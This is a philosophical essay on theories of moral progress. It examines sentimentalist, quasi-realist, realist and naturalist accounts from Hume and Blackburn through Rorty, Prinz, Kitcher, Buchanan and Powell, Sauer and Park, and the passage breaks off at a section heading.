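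Michael Smith thinks that disapproving of someone, rather than merely disliking him, involves thinking he has made a mistake. He also thinks moral failings can be mistakes only if reason requires moral concern. He suggests that this requirement might come from the principle that if I can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to some extent desirable. If this principle were as valid as the principle that we should want the means to our ends, anyone who ignored it would be reasoning badly. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind. Blackburn had already dismissed the search for a proof that nasty people are unreasonable as "the permanent chimaera" of moral philosophy.

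Another way to soften a rigid standard is to base it on what the people of 2026 would feel if they were better informed and more benevolent. They could then be wrong about animals, and the people of 2300 could correct them. But someone has to choose which improvements to include, and including benevolence already assumes a moral view. A sentimentalist therefore needs to explain how people can choose their ideals using feelings that are themselves open to criticism.

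### Refining responses and fitting emotions

In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), David Wiggins thought that neither a feeling nor the property it responds to comes first. People call things funny because those things amuse them, and then they argue about what belongs in the category. Someone who used to laugh whenever an actor fell over begins to notice timing. Some falls now bore her, and she laughs at pauses that she used to miss. Her amusement has changed along with her idea of what is funny, and she can explain the change by pointing to features of the performance. We can hardly explain "funny" without mentioning amusement, or "amusement" without mentioning the funny. Wiggins accepted this circularity because he was not trying to reduce either to something else.

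Cruelty may work similarly. People first group whippings and beatings together because they find them repellent. Someone then points out that a master who humiliates a servant every day, without touching him, treats the servant's misery the same way as one who beats him. Those who see the resemblance begin to feel repelled by humiliation too, which helps them notice it elsewhere. They have changed their standard for cruelty for a reason they could have understood beforehand, so this is not the kind of change that step 5 of the coherence objection requires.

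But people can refine a bad practice too. Under the code of honour that governed duelling, generations of gentlemen learned to detect insults that outsiders missed, in a tone of voice or a delayed bow, and to feel the degree of outrage that each called for. If finer discrimination and a matching response were enough for improvement, the code would have improved as it became more elaborate. A critic of duelling has to appeal to something besides refinement, such as the value of the lives lost.

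Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson look for a firmer basis in emotions they take to be part of human nature, among them fear, anger, amusement, shame, envy and disgust. Each involves seeing its object in a certain way. To fear a dog is to see it as a threat, and the fear is fitting if the dog really is one. For D'Arms and Jacobson, something is funny, shameful or enviable if the corresponding emotion fits it, regardless of what people actually feel. They warn against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion does not fit because feeling it would be wrong. A cruel joke may be funny even if nobody should laugh at it, and a friend's success may be enviable even if it would be mean to envy her.

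On this view, people can be wrong about values for a long time, and their emotions can improve. Families used to feel ashamed of a relative's epilepsy. If shame fits only what reflects badly on a person or his family, and an illness does not, those who stopped feeling ashamed got something right. Shame and anger are part of human nature, and people can't give them up at will, so they have a lasting reason to care what merits these emotions, though opinions about that may differ from age to age.

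The proposal works best for emotions like fear, where whether the emotion fits is mostly a factual question. It is harder to apply to anger. A man who escapes from slavery is angry with his master, the master is angry with him for escaping, and each thinks the other has wronged him. To decide whose anger is fitting, we have to decide who has wronged whom, which was the original dispute. D'Arms and Jacobson aim to explain values such as the shameful and the funny, and do not claim that each emotion by itself settles how people should act. To explain why ending slavery was progress, a sentimentalist needs some way to assess whole outlooks, not just single emotions.

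### Blackburn's improvements

Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to explain talk of moral truth, error and improvement while holding that moral judgements express attitudes. He begins with claims that seem to imply independent moral facts, such as the claim that killing children for fun would be wrong even if I approved of it. On his view, when I say this I am expressing disapproval of such killing, even in imagined situations where I approve of it, rather than describing a fact independent of all attitudes. Someone who says that slavery would still be wrong if everyone came to accept it is likewise condemning slavery in that imagined future. This gives her the advantage of a rigid standard without defining "wrong" by reference to the feelings people have in 2026.

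She also avoids its main disadvantage, because some of her attitudes are about other attitudes. She may admire people who are well informed, consistent, sensitive and imaginative, and know that she could be more so. To think that one of her moral views may be wrong is to think that she might abandon it if she improved in those ways. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn extended this into an account of moral truth. On his account, a moral judgement is true if it belongs to the set of attitudes that would result from taking every possible opportunity for improvement.

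A person in 2026 could use this to assess the imagined people of 2300 one change at a time. Suppose they stopped killing animals for food because they had learned more about what animals feel and had begun to imagine it vividly. By her own standards, minds ought to change in this way, so she has reason to think that they may be right and she wrong. Suppose instead that they came to accept leaving the old to die because a long famine had hardened them and they avoided thinking about it afterwards. She can regard that change as a corruption. She can therefore judge the two changes differently, which she could not do with the rigid standard, under which both were errors, or the moving standard, under which neither was.

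The comparison between ages need not be symmetrical. A merchant of 1700 relied on accurate information to do business and would have thought it foolish to prefer ignorance. If hearing what enslaved people said about their lives would have changed his mind about slavery, the change was an improvement partly by standards he already used. People in 2026 could return to his values only by forgetting or ignoring what they had learned, and they would not call that an improvement. Whether many merchants would have changed their minds is a historical and psychological question, but the possibility shows that "better" can mean more than "more like us".

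### When improvements lead to different places

Improvements to our attitudes may not all lead to a single set of attitudes, though Blackburn's account of truth assumes they do. Suppose Anna cares deeply about her family and also about strangers in need, and has money to give to one or the other. She thinks understanding either more fully would be an improvement. If she first spends a year working in a refugee camp, she comes to see large gifts to her own children as self-indulgent, and learning more about their wishes no longer sways her. If she first spends the year caring for a sick child, she comes to see giving the money to strangers as a kind of desertion, and working in the refugee camp later doesn't change her mind. Each year improved her by the standards she began with, but her final values depend on which came first, and each set of final values makes the other look like a loss.

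Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats failures to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If values are what we are all disposed to value and we turn out to have no common dispositions, then perhaps there are no values, or perhaps each group has its own. Vallentyne accepts a little disagreement. He suggests that an action may be neither permissible nor impermissible if some of the relevant people approve of it and others disapprove. He accepts that this goes against common sense, and says the theory would be implausible if too many actions fell into this category.

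Blackburn proposed a different approach, using an example from Hume's essay on taste. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If he prefers Tacitus but sees that equally good readers prefer Ovid, he should stop insisting that Tacitus is better. Recognising that equally good readers can differ improves his judgement, which becomes that both preferences are admirable.

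This is persuasive about literature and some moral choices. Anna may well conclude that a decent person could give the money either way. It works less well if one path of improvement ends in condemning the slaughter of animals and the other in accepting it. Saying that both attitudes are admirable, and that people may therefore follow either, favors the side that accepts the slaughter, because it implies that people may kill animals for food, which the other side denies.

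Branching therefore limits moral progress but doesn't rule it out. If every path of improvement leads away from slavery, abolition is progress whichever path people later take. Once two societies' paths diverge, there may be no fact about which has the better values, though each can still improve or decline by standards that both accept. The limit is more serious the earlier paths diverge. If people who start from ordinary concerns soon arrive at irreconcilable values, most large moral changes will be improvements only by one side's standards.

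### Testing values by other values

The American philosopher Sharon Street defends Humean constructivism. She holds that something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgements about reasons. No values are exempt from scrutiny, but we can't examine them all at once, and we have no point of view outside all of them. A slaveholder who prizes liberty and thinks nobody should profit from another person's misery holds views that conflict with his way of life. If he keeps those views and notices the conflict, he has reason to give up owning people.

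Park responds similarly to the charge that values based on desire are arbitrary. He argues that we can assess each of our aims and desires in light of the others and, following Lenman, notes that many desires are stable over time and widely shared. This makes agreement easier to reach but does not guarantee it, and a widely shared desire can still be bad.

The slaveholder can also remove the conflict by deciding that liberty is only for people like himself, or that he has been too soft about misery. Consistency alone does not favour one way of removing it over another. The outcome depends on which of his concerns are stronger and more closely connected with everything else he cares about. Someone who loves his children and has himself suffered injustice will find it hard to stop caring about misery altogether, though others may find it easier.

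The hardest case for constructivists is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard introduced and Street discussed. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He is well informed, has imagined his victims' pain in detail and enjoys it, and none of his other desires gives him a reason to stop. By Street's test he has most reason to torture people, and she accepts this. She points out that real people, including the historical Caligula, are never so simple, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock such a man up.

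Many readers find it intolerable to say that Caligula has made no mistake, because they think he is making the worst mistake a person can make. Michael Smith would add that if Caligula has made no mistake, we can dislike him but not disapprove of him. But we can disapprove of someone without thinking he has made a mistake.

We condemn a torturer because of what he does to his victims and because we want to stop him. Neither reason depends on his having made an error, and we don't check his reasoning first. People who love Leningrad have no similar reason to oppose people who love Berlin.

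For the history of morals, Caligula is a less important case than a society whose members are kind to one another but have arranged their beliefs, laws and feelings around excluding some other group. If such a society were coherent enough, its members might have no reason, by Street's test, to include anyone else. Lenman's version of the theory helps a little because it is about living together. In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) takes someone who calls torture wrong to be expressing unwillingness to accept any community code that permits it. People who have to share limited space need a way to settle such disagreements, so the excluded can resist a code that ignores them. But if they are powerless, or are animals, nobody has to reach an agreement with them.

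### Egan's objection

Blackburn does not have to say that Caligula's values are right for Caligula, since he can simply condemn them. But this gives rise to another difficulty, which Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, set out in 2007. Lenman illustrates it with two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. Both know all the facts, and no change that either would regard as an improvement would alter his opinion. Egan calls such a disagreement fundamental. His argument, as it applies to Blackburn, runs roughly as follows:

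1. For me to think that a moral belief of mine may be mistaken is to think that some improvement in my outlook would lead me to give it up.
2. A belief of mine is stable if no such improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. So I cannot think that a belief of mine is both stable and mistaken.
4. I can think this about your beliefs, because I can reject them however stable they are.
5. So I have a guarantee against a kind of moral error to which you are exposed.

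Blackburn had written that it would be "unpardonably smug" to think oneself immune from error in a way that others are not. If Egan is right, Blackburn's own theory commits him to thinking this. This matters for moral progress because a generation in the same position could think that its deepest values might change, but not that they needed to.

One reply is that nobody knows which of their beliefs are stable. A planter in 1700 might have been wrongly sure that no amount of experience would change his mind about slavery. This is a good reason for modesty in practice, but as Lenman notes, it leaves the asymmetry in place, since I would still have the guarantee for whichever of my beliefs were stable.

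Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two ideas. One is that a belief is true if no improvement would undermine it, and the other is that it is true if nothing *I would regard* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only the first, which gives nobody a special guarantee against error. Suppose I admire toughness and regard any loss of pity as an improvement. My contempt for the weak might survive every change I would welcome and still be mistaken, because some of the changes I would resist are the real improvements.

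This answer works for any particular standard of improvement. I can doubt my admiration for toughness by considering what people I respect think of it, or how it fits with my love for my children. Each doubt depends on some other attitude I am not doubting at the time. Lenman therefore thinks Blackburn's answer may not be enough. If everyone I admire, or could come to admire by improving, agrees with me, it is hard to see what a quasi-realist could mean by saying I might still be wrong.

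Michael Ridge argued in 2015 that Egan's objection conflates what *would* happen with what *could* happen. Perhaps no improvement would lead me to abandon a belief, even though one could. Similarly, a sober driver would get home safely tonight but could still crash. I can then regard a belief as stable and still admit that it might be mistaken. This covers more of what people ordinarily mean when they admit they may be wrong, but it does not help with beliefs that no improvement could dislodge, if such beliefs exist.

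Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons instead deny that a quasi-realist has to make sense of every such thought about one's own fallibility. They have a point, since few people other than philosophers wonder whether a belief could survive every possible improvement and still be false. But quasi-realists promised to preserve ordinary moral thought, and a person who says "Perhaps we are all wrong" after studying the cruelties that people in the past confidently committed may well have this wider worry in mind.

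Lenman replies by treating smugness as a vice at the opposite extreme from a complete lack of confidence in one's convictions, with healthy confidence in between. He says he is "pretty smug" about his belief that torture is wrong and doubts that anyone will blame him, but adds that history is full of people who were just as sure of beliefs he rejects. Smugness depends on how a person conducts herself in disagreements, and a quasi-realist can ask of herself the same humility she asks of others. This shows that quasi-realists need not be smug, but it doesn't explain what the thought Egan says they cannot have would mean for them.

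A narrow version of Egan's objection still holds. Quasi-realists can say that their values and their ideas of what counts as improvement may be mistaken, and that a later generation may correct both. But they cannot easily say that an outlook with no room for improvement might still be wrong. This is a much smaller problem than the coherence objection claimed. People can still judge the sentiments that changed by those that survived, and by their views about how minds ought to change.

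### The realist's answer

Robust realists find this concession revealing. On Blackburn's account, we express approval when we call a change an improvement, and we express further approval when we defend that judgment. Realists object that however long we continue, we are still only approving of ourselves. They hold that the abolitionists recognised the fact that slavery was wrong, rather than merely developing an outlook we admire, and that this was a fact even when almost nobody with power recognised it and would have been one if nobody ever had. Without such facts, realists argue, there would be no difference between getting better and liking what we have become.

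Realism matches how many people think about abolition. It also gives Egan's worry a simple meaning, which is that an outlook could survive every improvement its holders could recognise and still be wrong, because the moral facts never depended on it. Realists need no special treatment of branching either, because if Anna's two paths lead to incompatible values, at most one set of values is correct, even if she can never tell which.

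Realists must also explain how anyone comes to know these facts. Lenman complains that many of them rely on intuition without describing how it works. Street's "Darwinian dilemma" makes the complaint more precise. Evolution has greatly influenced what human beings value. Either natural selection tended to give our ancestors true beliefs about independent values, or it did not. Street thinks the first option is bad science, because we can explain why creatures who cared for their children left more descendants without supposing it was independently true that they should care for them. On the second option, our values would match the independent ones only by extraordinary luck, since the independent ones could be anything at all. A realist could then explain what moral progress is without having any reason to think it has ever happened.

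Some realists reply that survival is at least somewhat good, so creatures that evolved to value survival and what promotes it will have roughly correct values. This may be true, but natural selection would have led us to believe that survival is good even if it were not. A realist who relies on this belief is testing some values by others she already trusts, as sentimentalists do.

Street turned the same dilemma against quasi-realists. If they say moral truths do not depend on our minds, they too must explain why evolution would have led us to those truths. Gibbard answered by distinguishing vast realism from tempered realism. A vast realist treats moral judgements as signs of separate facts, as a thermometer reading is a sign of the temperature, and so has to show that these judgements are reliable. A tempered realist has standards for deciding when to trust a moral judgement, but does not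 treat it as a sign of separate facts. Gibbard thinks quasi-realists need to imitate only tempered realism. Lenman agrees, and thinks this modest objectivity is enough for people to reason together about how to live.

The quasi-realist account of "better" does not give realists everything they want. Suppose every change the people of 2026 could regard as an improvement would eventually lead to accepting that the helpless old should die. A quasi-realist who is horrified by this can keep looking for the step that was not really an improvement, or begin to doubt her horror. A realist can say that abandoning the old would be wrong even if there were no such step, but she would be relying on the same horror, with no further evidence that it was correct.

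## Naturalist theories of moral progress since the 1990s

A quasi-realist can explain what "better" means without saying which historical changes were improvements or what caused them. Since the 1990s several philosophers have tried to answer both questions without appealing to anything beyond human beings and their circumstances. Most draw on Hume, Smith or John Dewey, the American pragmatist who regarded moral rules as tools for solving problems. They disagree about what improves and how much human nature hinders progress.

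### Rorty's sentimental education

The American philosopher Richard Rorty set out his view in his 1993 Oxford Amnesty Lecture, *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*. According to Fernandes's *Richard Rorty On Rights*, Rorty argued that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that we should concentrate on "sentimental education" instead. By this he meant telling people detailed stories about strangers until they see those strangers as "one of us". Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* quotes an earlier book in which he gave this task to ethnographers, journalists and especially novelists, not to theorists. For Rorty, moral progress is the resulting growth of fellow feeling, which he hoped would lead to a world in which everyone cares what happens to everyone else.

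The lecture begins with David Rieff's reports from the war in Bosnia. A Serb guard drove a van over Muslim prisoners lying in rows, waiting for interrogation. Rieff wrote that the Serbs no longer regarded the Muslims as human. Arguments for human rights would have been wasted on such a guard, because he could agree that all human beings have rights and still not count his prisoners as human.

But Bosnia is an awkward case for Rorty, because many Serbs had lived and worked alongside Muslims before the war and already knew them better than they could have from reading a novel. Nationalists also told moving stories about Serb suffering, which led people to hate other groups. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009) concludes that sentimental education is an inadequate response to present human rights problems, and proposes combining Rorty's emphasis on sentiment with an analysis of responsibility.

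Rorty had a partial answer, because he did not rely on stories alone. Wilkinson (2025) notes in *On Progress*, an Oxford thesis in political theory, that Rorty credited the US Supreme Court with most of the moral progress of the later twentieth century, because it had invoked constitutional rights. A court can protect people whom the majority still dislikes. But judges who extend a right to a new group have to reason about whom it covers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reason is useless.

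When interviewers asked Rorty how he could criticise the current rules of his own society, he replied that we can only take ideals from our tradition and show that we have not fulfilled them. American abolitionists did this with the Declaration of Independence. A sentimentalist can use this standard, though it helps critics less where the tradition contains no suitable ideal.

Rorty also thought that people need some security before stories can affect them. *The Role of Sentiment in Grounding Human Rights* quotes his line that "sentimental education only works on people who can relax long enough to listen." Later theories give this condition a much larger role.

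### Prinz's standards from outside morality

The American philosopher Jesse Prinz is openly a relativist. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he holds that an action is wrong for a group if the group's sentiments condemn it, so the same action can be wrong for one group and right for another. We will therefore always find our present values better than our past ones, for the trivial reason that they are ours. Prinz is more interested in how people could recognise that a value they do not hold would be better than one they do.

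People can start by checking their norms against one another. Someone may think it acceptable to ignore starvation in distant countries and also believe in being kind to strangers. If a friend points out the conflict, she may start sending money abroad, or she may decide that she owes kindness only to strangers she meets. Prinz says that people usually prefer the smallest revision that removes a conflict, and limiting kindness to strangers she meets would be a small one.

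Since consistency alone will not settle such cases, Prinz adds other standards. A moral system is better, other things being equal, if it does not rest on false beliefs, is easy to live by, keeps society stable, protects people from pain and helps them lead fulfilling lives. It is also better if its norms are general, make sense to many people, remain acceptable when people examine their history honestly, and fit dispositions that people had before morality, such as helping and sharing. Prinz admits that these standards can conflict and that cultures weigh them differently.

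Prinz's main example is an imagined wealthy white American of the mid-nineteenth century who accepts slavery. This man believes that Africans are inferior, but the science behind the belief is bad. He values freedom and rewards people for merit, and slavery conflicts with both. It also causes enormous suffering, and it is unstable because enslaved people may revolt. Considering these points might not make him an abolitionist overnight, but Prinz expects him to begin to dislike slavery, which would prepare him to condemn it morally.

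Prinz does not claim that abolition happened this way. He suggests that greed and fear played a part in the United States' 1808 ban on importing slaves. Virginians were earning more from selling enslaved people than from using them on plantations, and a ban on imports would raise the price. Politicians were also afraid that people brought from Haiti would spread news of its revolution. He also says that many white American men supported votes for women because they expected native-born white women to dilute the votes of immigrants and African Americans. By his standards, these changes were improvements even though the motives were often bad.

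Sato (2008), in *Reading Prinz's The Emotional Construction of Morals*, reports that participants in a Tokyo seminar worried that Prinz had described practical progress in moral systems rather than moral progress. Prinz gives them some reason to think so, since he says that a system that does better by his standards is neither more moral nor truer, and even a psychopath could care about some of those standards.

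If the man in the example counts everyone's well-being equally, he is already using a demanding moral standard. If he counts only his own, he may have little reason to object to slavery while he is comfortable. Prinz concedes that reform is difficult when those in power are not suffering. He also mentions the man's natural sympathy with people in distress, which is a better answer. Sympathy can move the man before he has any moral view about slavery, and it can become a moral sentiment once he sets aside his own interests. He can then call abolition a moral improvement, though on Prinz's theory the claim will be true only relative to sentiments like his.

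The standards can at least be used against moral views that people hold dear. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Emotional Construction of Morals* uses them against Prinz, who accuses Western liberals of "moral myopia" for playing down purity, authority and rank. The reviewer replies that people in a society with many religions may live better if the law deals mainly with harm, fairness and rights.

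### Kitcher and the problems morality solves

In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), the British philosopher Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a "social technology" that our ancestors invented to remedy failures of altruism, in which members of a group ignore one another's interests. For example, they may take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, use up what they share, or fight over status. Rules against such conduct help a group stay together. When new conflicts arise, people make progress by changing the rules to resolve them.

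Kitcher thus measures progress by the problems people overcome rather than by how close they are to a final goal. Wilkinson gives two reasons why this is attractive. Isaiah Berlin feared that anyone who believed in a perfect final society would think any sacrifice justified to reach it, and Kitcher's theory offers no such justification. The theory also lets societies solve their problems in different ways, without treating Europe's history as the model.

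Kitcher claims that ethics arose because it remedied failures of altruism, and that remedying them is what ethics is. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Pain, for example, probably evolved because it made animals avoid injury, but there may be more to pain than avoiding injury. Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people can examine their norms and find errors in them, including errors about what progress is. They conclude that we should not define progress by any function we can now identify. People may decide to help the victims of a famine abroad, for instance, even if this does nothing to hold their own society together.

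A harder question is who decides what counts as a problem. In his 2021 book, Kitcher says that a situation is morally problematic, at least at first sight, if some person or group resents that the accepted morality permits it. Wilkinson objects that oppressed people do not always resent their treatment. Some Dalits, whom the Hindu caste system placed at the bottom of society, believed that their actions in a past life had put them there, and that accepting their duties would earn them a better position in the next. A government can also remove a complaint by sending the complainants to a prison camp.

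Kitcher answers with an ideal conversation in which everyone a change would affect is represented. The participants know one another's wishes and how those wishes shift as they talk. According to Park, Kitcher also requires them to overcome factual errors, failures of sympathy and the false consciousness that bad institutions produce. Neither the prison camp nor the Dalits' resignation would pass this test.

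Amia Srinivasan replied that Kitcher had built a moral principle into the conversation by requiring the participants to treat one another as equals. Kitcher answered that human beings are naturally responsive to one another, able to detect other people's attitudes and adjust to them. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent with the theory's starting point, our lack of altruism. But as Hume thought, people can have enough sympathy to respond to others sometimes and too little to do so reliably.

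Srinivasan is still right that equality does not follow from natural responsiveness. A servant may be very responsive to his master's moods while the master hardly notices the servant's. Requiring equal attention to both is a moral position. This is a problem for Kitcher if he wants a morally neutral test of progress, but a sentimentalist does not need one. She can say openly that her standard includes her own sympathy with people whom others ignore.

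Wilkinson also applies the conversation to American slavery. The participants might agree to free only the children of enslaved people, to compensate owners, to confine slavery to the states that already had it, or to send freed people to Liberia, and the theory gives no way of ranking these options. He thinks the participants could not choose immediate abolition, because the owners' interests count too. That underestimates what Kitcher asks of the owners, since a man who fully took in what enslaved people wanted might no longer want to own them. But he might still want to, and a procedure that requires his agreement would leave them enslaved until he gave it.

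The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has a related theory that relies less on complaints. She looks for crises and contradictions in a society's way of life, and counts a change as progress if people reach it by learning from earlier failures. Wilkinson's counterexample is suttee, the custom by which some Hindu widows burned themselves on their husbands' funeral pyres. It caused no crisis, and many people thought it virtuous. Yet he also records that Indian campaigners, as well as missionaries, condemned it before the colonial government banned it in 1829, so some members of that society had seen that the practice was wrong without a crisis to prompt them.

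### The argument that evolution caps inclusion

All these theories assume that people can extend their concern to those they now exclude. Others doubt it, among them Francis Fukuyama and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Sauer and colleagues call their argument "evoconservatism". Written out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. Human moral psychology evolved among small groups of hunter-gatherers that competed intensely with one another.
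2. Groups whose members cooperated usually did better than groups whose members did not.
3. Cooperation with outsiders usually brought no such advantage, and hostility towards them often did.
4. People therefore inherited dispositions to cooperate within their group and to exclude outsiders.
5. These dispositions are fixed and work in much the same way in every environment.
6. So people will find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to extend moral concern far beyond their own group and keep it there.

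The argument depends heavily on step 5, which does not follow from the earlier steps. A trait can be a product of natural selection and still vary with circumstances. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they detect chemicals from predators. The helmet is an adaptation, but nobody could predict a particular flea's shape without knowing whether its pond contained predators.

Buchanan and Powell think human beings evolved to exclude outsiders from moral concern under conditions such as threat and scarcity. On their view, people narrow their moral concern when outsiders seem likely to attack them, infect them or take what they need, and can widen it when life is safer. This makes evolutionary sense, because a group that welcomed strangers in dangerous times might lose everything, while a group that shunned them in safe times would miss chances to trade and learn.

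Their evidence, as Sauer and colleagues summarise it, is that modern morality is already more inclusive than step 6 allows. They point to the abolition of slavery, the end of colonial rule, and the movements for human rights and animal rights. If evolution had fixed the limits of our concern at our own group, these changes should not have happened.

A defender of step 6 can reply that laws may become more inclusive while feelings do not. The American ban on importing slaves is a good example, if Prinz is right about the motives behind it. The animal rights movement is harder to explain this way. Animals cannot vote, trade or rebel, so people who campaign for them gain little in return. But those campaigners are a minority, and most people still eat meat.

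The examples therefore disprove a strict limit that applies to everybody, but they do not rule out every limit, because even a flexible trait has a range. A water flea, for example, can grow a helmet but not wings. Similarly, under good conditions human concern may extend to all of humanity but, for most people, never to fish.

### When moral gains should reverse

The two views differ on when moral gains will disappear. On a simple version of the fixed view, people's feelings alone would lead them to treat outsiders much worse than members of their own group, and laws and moral teaching narrow that gap only as long as someone maintains them. On a simple version of the flexible view, the gap narrows when people feel safe and widens when they feel threatened, whatever the laws say.

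| Conditions | Fixed view | Flexible view |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, laws and teaching kept up | 60 | 60 |
| Safe, laws and teaching lapse | 20 | 60 |
| Threatened, laws and teaching kept up | 60 | 20 |
| Threatened, laws and teaching lapse | 20 | 20 |

The two views predict the same outcome for a safe society with good laws and for a threatened society without them, so only the cases in the middle rows can distinguish the views. If people in a prosperous and peaceful country turn against outsiders as soon as the schools and courts stop defending those outsiders, that favours the fixed view. If people turn against outsiders during a war or an epidemic while every law stays in force, that favours the flexible view.

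Recovery would also differ. On the fixed view, outsiders get better treatment again only after someone rebuilds the laws and teaching, while on the flexible view their treatment improves once the danger has passed. Both the decline and the recovery could happen within a few years, since neither requires a change in what people inherit.

These versions are too simple. Buchanan and Powell do not think laws are irrelevant, and good institutions are one of the things that make people safe. A defender of the fixed view could likewise accept that war makes laws harder to enforce. If safety and laws each added 20 to a base of 20, both middle rows would read 40, and the dispute would be about how much each contributes.

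The flexible view is more hopeful about what people can become, but it implies that their gains can be lost. People respond to the threats they perceive, real or not. A politician who persuades a safe population that immigrants carry disease could narrow its concern almost as much as an epidemic would. A government that wanted to preserve inclusive feelings would therefore have to prevent both poverty and false alarms about outsiders.

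Some survey evidence fits the flexible view. According to the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, material security, education and access to information predict a society's tolerance and support for equality better than its main religion or its region does. This does not show that security is the cause, because education and contact might have most of the effect.

Security cannot be enough by itself for moral progress. Buchanan and Powell retell Tocqueville's story of a letter a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions that after a tax protest in the neighbouring village, the authorities broke the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She calls this a fine example that would teach people not to throw stones in their governors' gardens. She was rich, and the victims were her neighbours, but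 Tocqueville thought the extreme inequality between them had left her unable to see them as people like herself.

Inequality also helps sustain false beliefs. If a society keeps women out of school and gives them only menial work, few of them can show their abilities, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they are incapable. Some reform may have to happen before most people can see why more is needed.

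Buchanan and Powell define moral progress only provisionally. They count improvements such as better compliance with valid norms and better motives, but expect later generations to correct their list. They also count it as progress when people achieve reform by better means, such as law instead of war. For example, they say Britain ended slavery in its empire without bloodshed, while the American Civil War killed around 700,000 combatants. They overstate the contrast, since the authorities in Jamaica killed hundreds of enslaved people after the uprising of 1831–32.

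They consider the complaint that such a modest definition is empty. They reply in part that we can trust some judgements of progress more than others, such as those people reach with good information, with nobody's viewpoint excluded and without extreme inequality. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth makes a similar argument, reported on the Blog of the APA, that poverty, ignorance and isolation are bad conditions for doing mathematics or science, and he sees no reason why they should be good conditions for moral judgement. Westermarck would accept that education corrects beliefs but deny that it settles how much anyone should care about foreigners. Smyth's argument is therefore stronger against prejudices that rest on mistakes than against indifference.

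### Sauer on institutions

Hanno Sauer agrees that evolution sets no important limit on moral progress, but he looks for progress in institutions more than in minds. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he counts any morally desirable social change as progress, and thinks the widening of moral concern is often a by-product of other gains. He argues that social change tends towards improvement, although it has no final destination and improvement is not guaranteed. New knowledge, technology, social movements and the growth of societies produce moral gains. Institutions preserve these gains and pass them on, so each generation starts with more than the last.

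Institutions can also work around our limited sympathy. Markets, for example, lead even people who care only about their own profit to cooperate with strangers all over the world. If this is right, the conservative argument could be correct about human feelings and still wrong about what societies can achieve.

Women's suffrage in the United States illustrates how institutions can store moral progress. Some white American men supported it for racist reasons, but the law they helped to pass outlasted those reasons. Women who reached voting age later did not have to win the argument again, and officials had to count their ballots whether or not they approved. But southern states kept most Black women from voting for decades afterwards, through institutions that preserved racial discrimination in the same way.

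The main difficulty for Sauer is that institutions can accumulate wrongs as well as gains. In Prinz's history of slavery, each stage built on the one before. Slavery began largely with the capture of defeated enemies, then grew into a trade that seized people to sell them, and later into a system that bred them like cattle. Counting enslaved people in the census used to allocate presidential votes gave southern states more power to protect slavery.

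Sauer accepts that there will always be periods of decline. He takes his motto from Emerson, "things refuse to be mismanaged for long", and thinks that cruel or foolish arrangements create pressures against themselves. But slavery lasted for thousands of years. Sauer explains persuasively how societies preserve gains, but less persuasively why gains should tend to outnumber losses.

Sauer also denies that progress requires moral facts independent of our minds. Realists often argue that the best explanation for why societies that once disagreed have moved towards the same values is that they have all been discovering the same moral facts. Sauer thinks there is no such movement to explain, because there is strong evidence that people in all cultures and periods have shared their basic values.

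Hume said something similar about the primary sentiments. In both cases the agreement is very general. Almost everyone values fairness and cooperation, but countries differ enormously over whether to accept homosexuality. If opinion on such questions converged, realists could offer their explanation again. Sauer would then need a different explanation, perhaps that people had become richer, better educated and more used to dealing with strangers. That explanation would be at least as good, because we know how these changes affect people, and nobody has shown how an independent moral fact would.

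### Park's sentimentalism and Wilkinson's challenge

Park connects these ideas to Hume and Smith. Like Kitcher, Park thinks that moral progress consists in solving the problems of living together, but adds that people use their moral feelings to find and solve these problems. They approve of a new norm because of how it affects people they sympathise with, and the results shape what they feel next time. Hume's general point of view and Smith's impartial spectator help them correct those feelings.

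Park accepts that the spectator may share the errors of the community that formed it, as an Athenian's spectator might have been wrong about infanticide. Park takes a remedy from Dewey, who treated moral inquiry as a kind of experiment that people conduct together. Athenians could have asked mothers what it was like to give up a child, tried supporting poor families for a few years, and compared the results. But they might not have wanted to, since the practice did not trouble them.

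That leaves the question of why anyone who benefits from an injustice should join the inquiry. Park replies that morality has authority because it solves problems that people share. Park aims to reassure people who already have moral feelings, not to prove that every conceivable agent must be moral. Park also follows Smith in thinking that people enjoy cooperation. These are good reasons for most people to take part in moral life, but they give a slaveholder less reason to listen to the people he enslaves, because he already has pleasant company among his equals.

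Wilkinson rejects defining progress as problem-solving. He argues that nobody can identify a genuine problem, choose a legitimate solution or criticise the result without first having moral standards, and that those standards must point to a goal. His own theory starts from the critical theorist Amy Allen's view that we can judge progress only by the standards of our own historical context. He combines this view with Michael Walzer's method of criticising a society by interpreting the values its members share.

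He is right that problem-solving needs a standard, but Park has one in the moral sentiments. It is less clear that people also need a goal. A doctor can tell that a patient is recovering without knowing what perfect health would be, and people can see that it was better to stop burning widows without agreeing on an ideal society. They may need something closer to a goal when two reforms conflict and they must decide which matters more.

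Wilkinson also doubts that such theories can predict who will bring about future progress. In the mid-1970s, someone who looked back at Indian independence, the American civil rights movement and the protests against the Vietnam War might have put her hopes in mass movements of believers, workers and students. In 1979 much the same kind of movement made the Iranian Revolution. Dewey's comparison with experiments suggests a practical response, which is to judge a movement by its results and keep the power to change course. But Iranians who came to regret supporting the revolution soon found they had lost most of that power.

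## Evidence on how far moral feelings change

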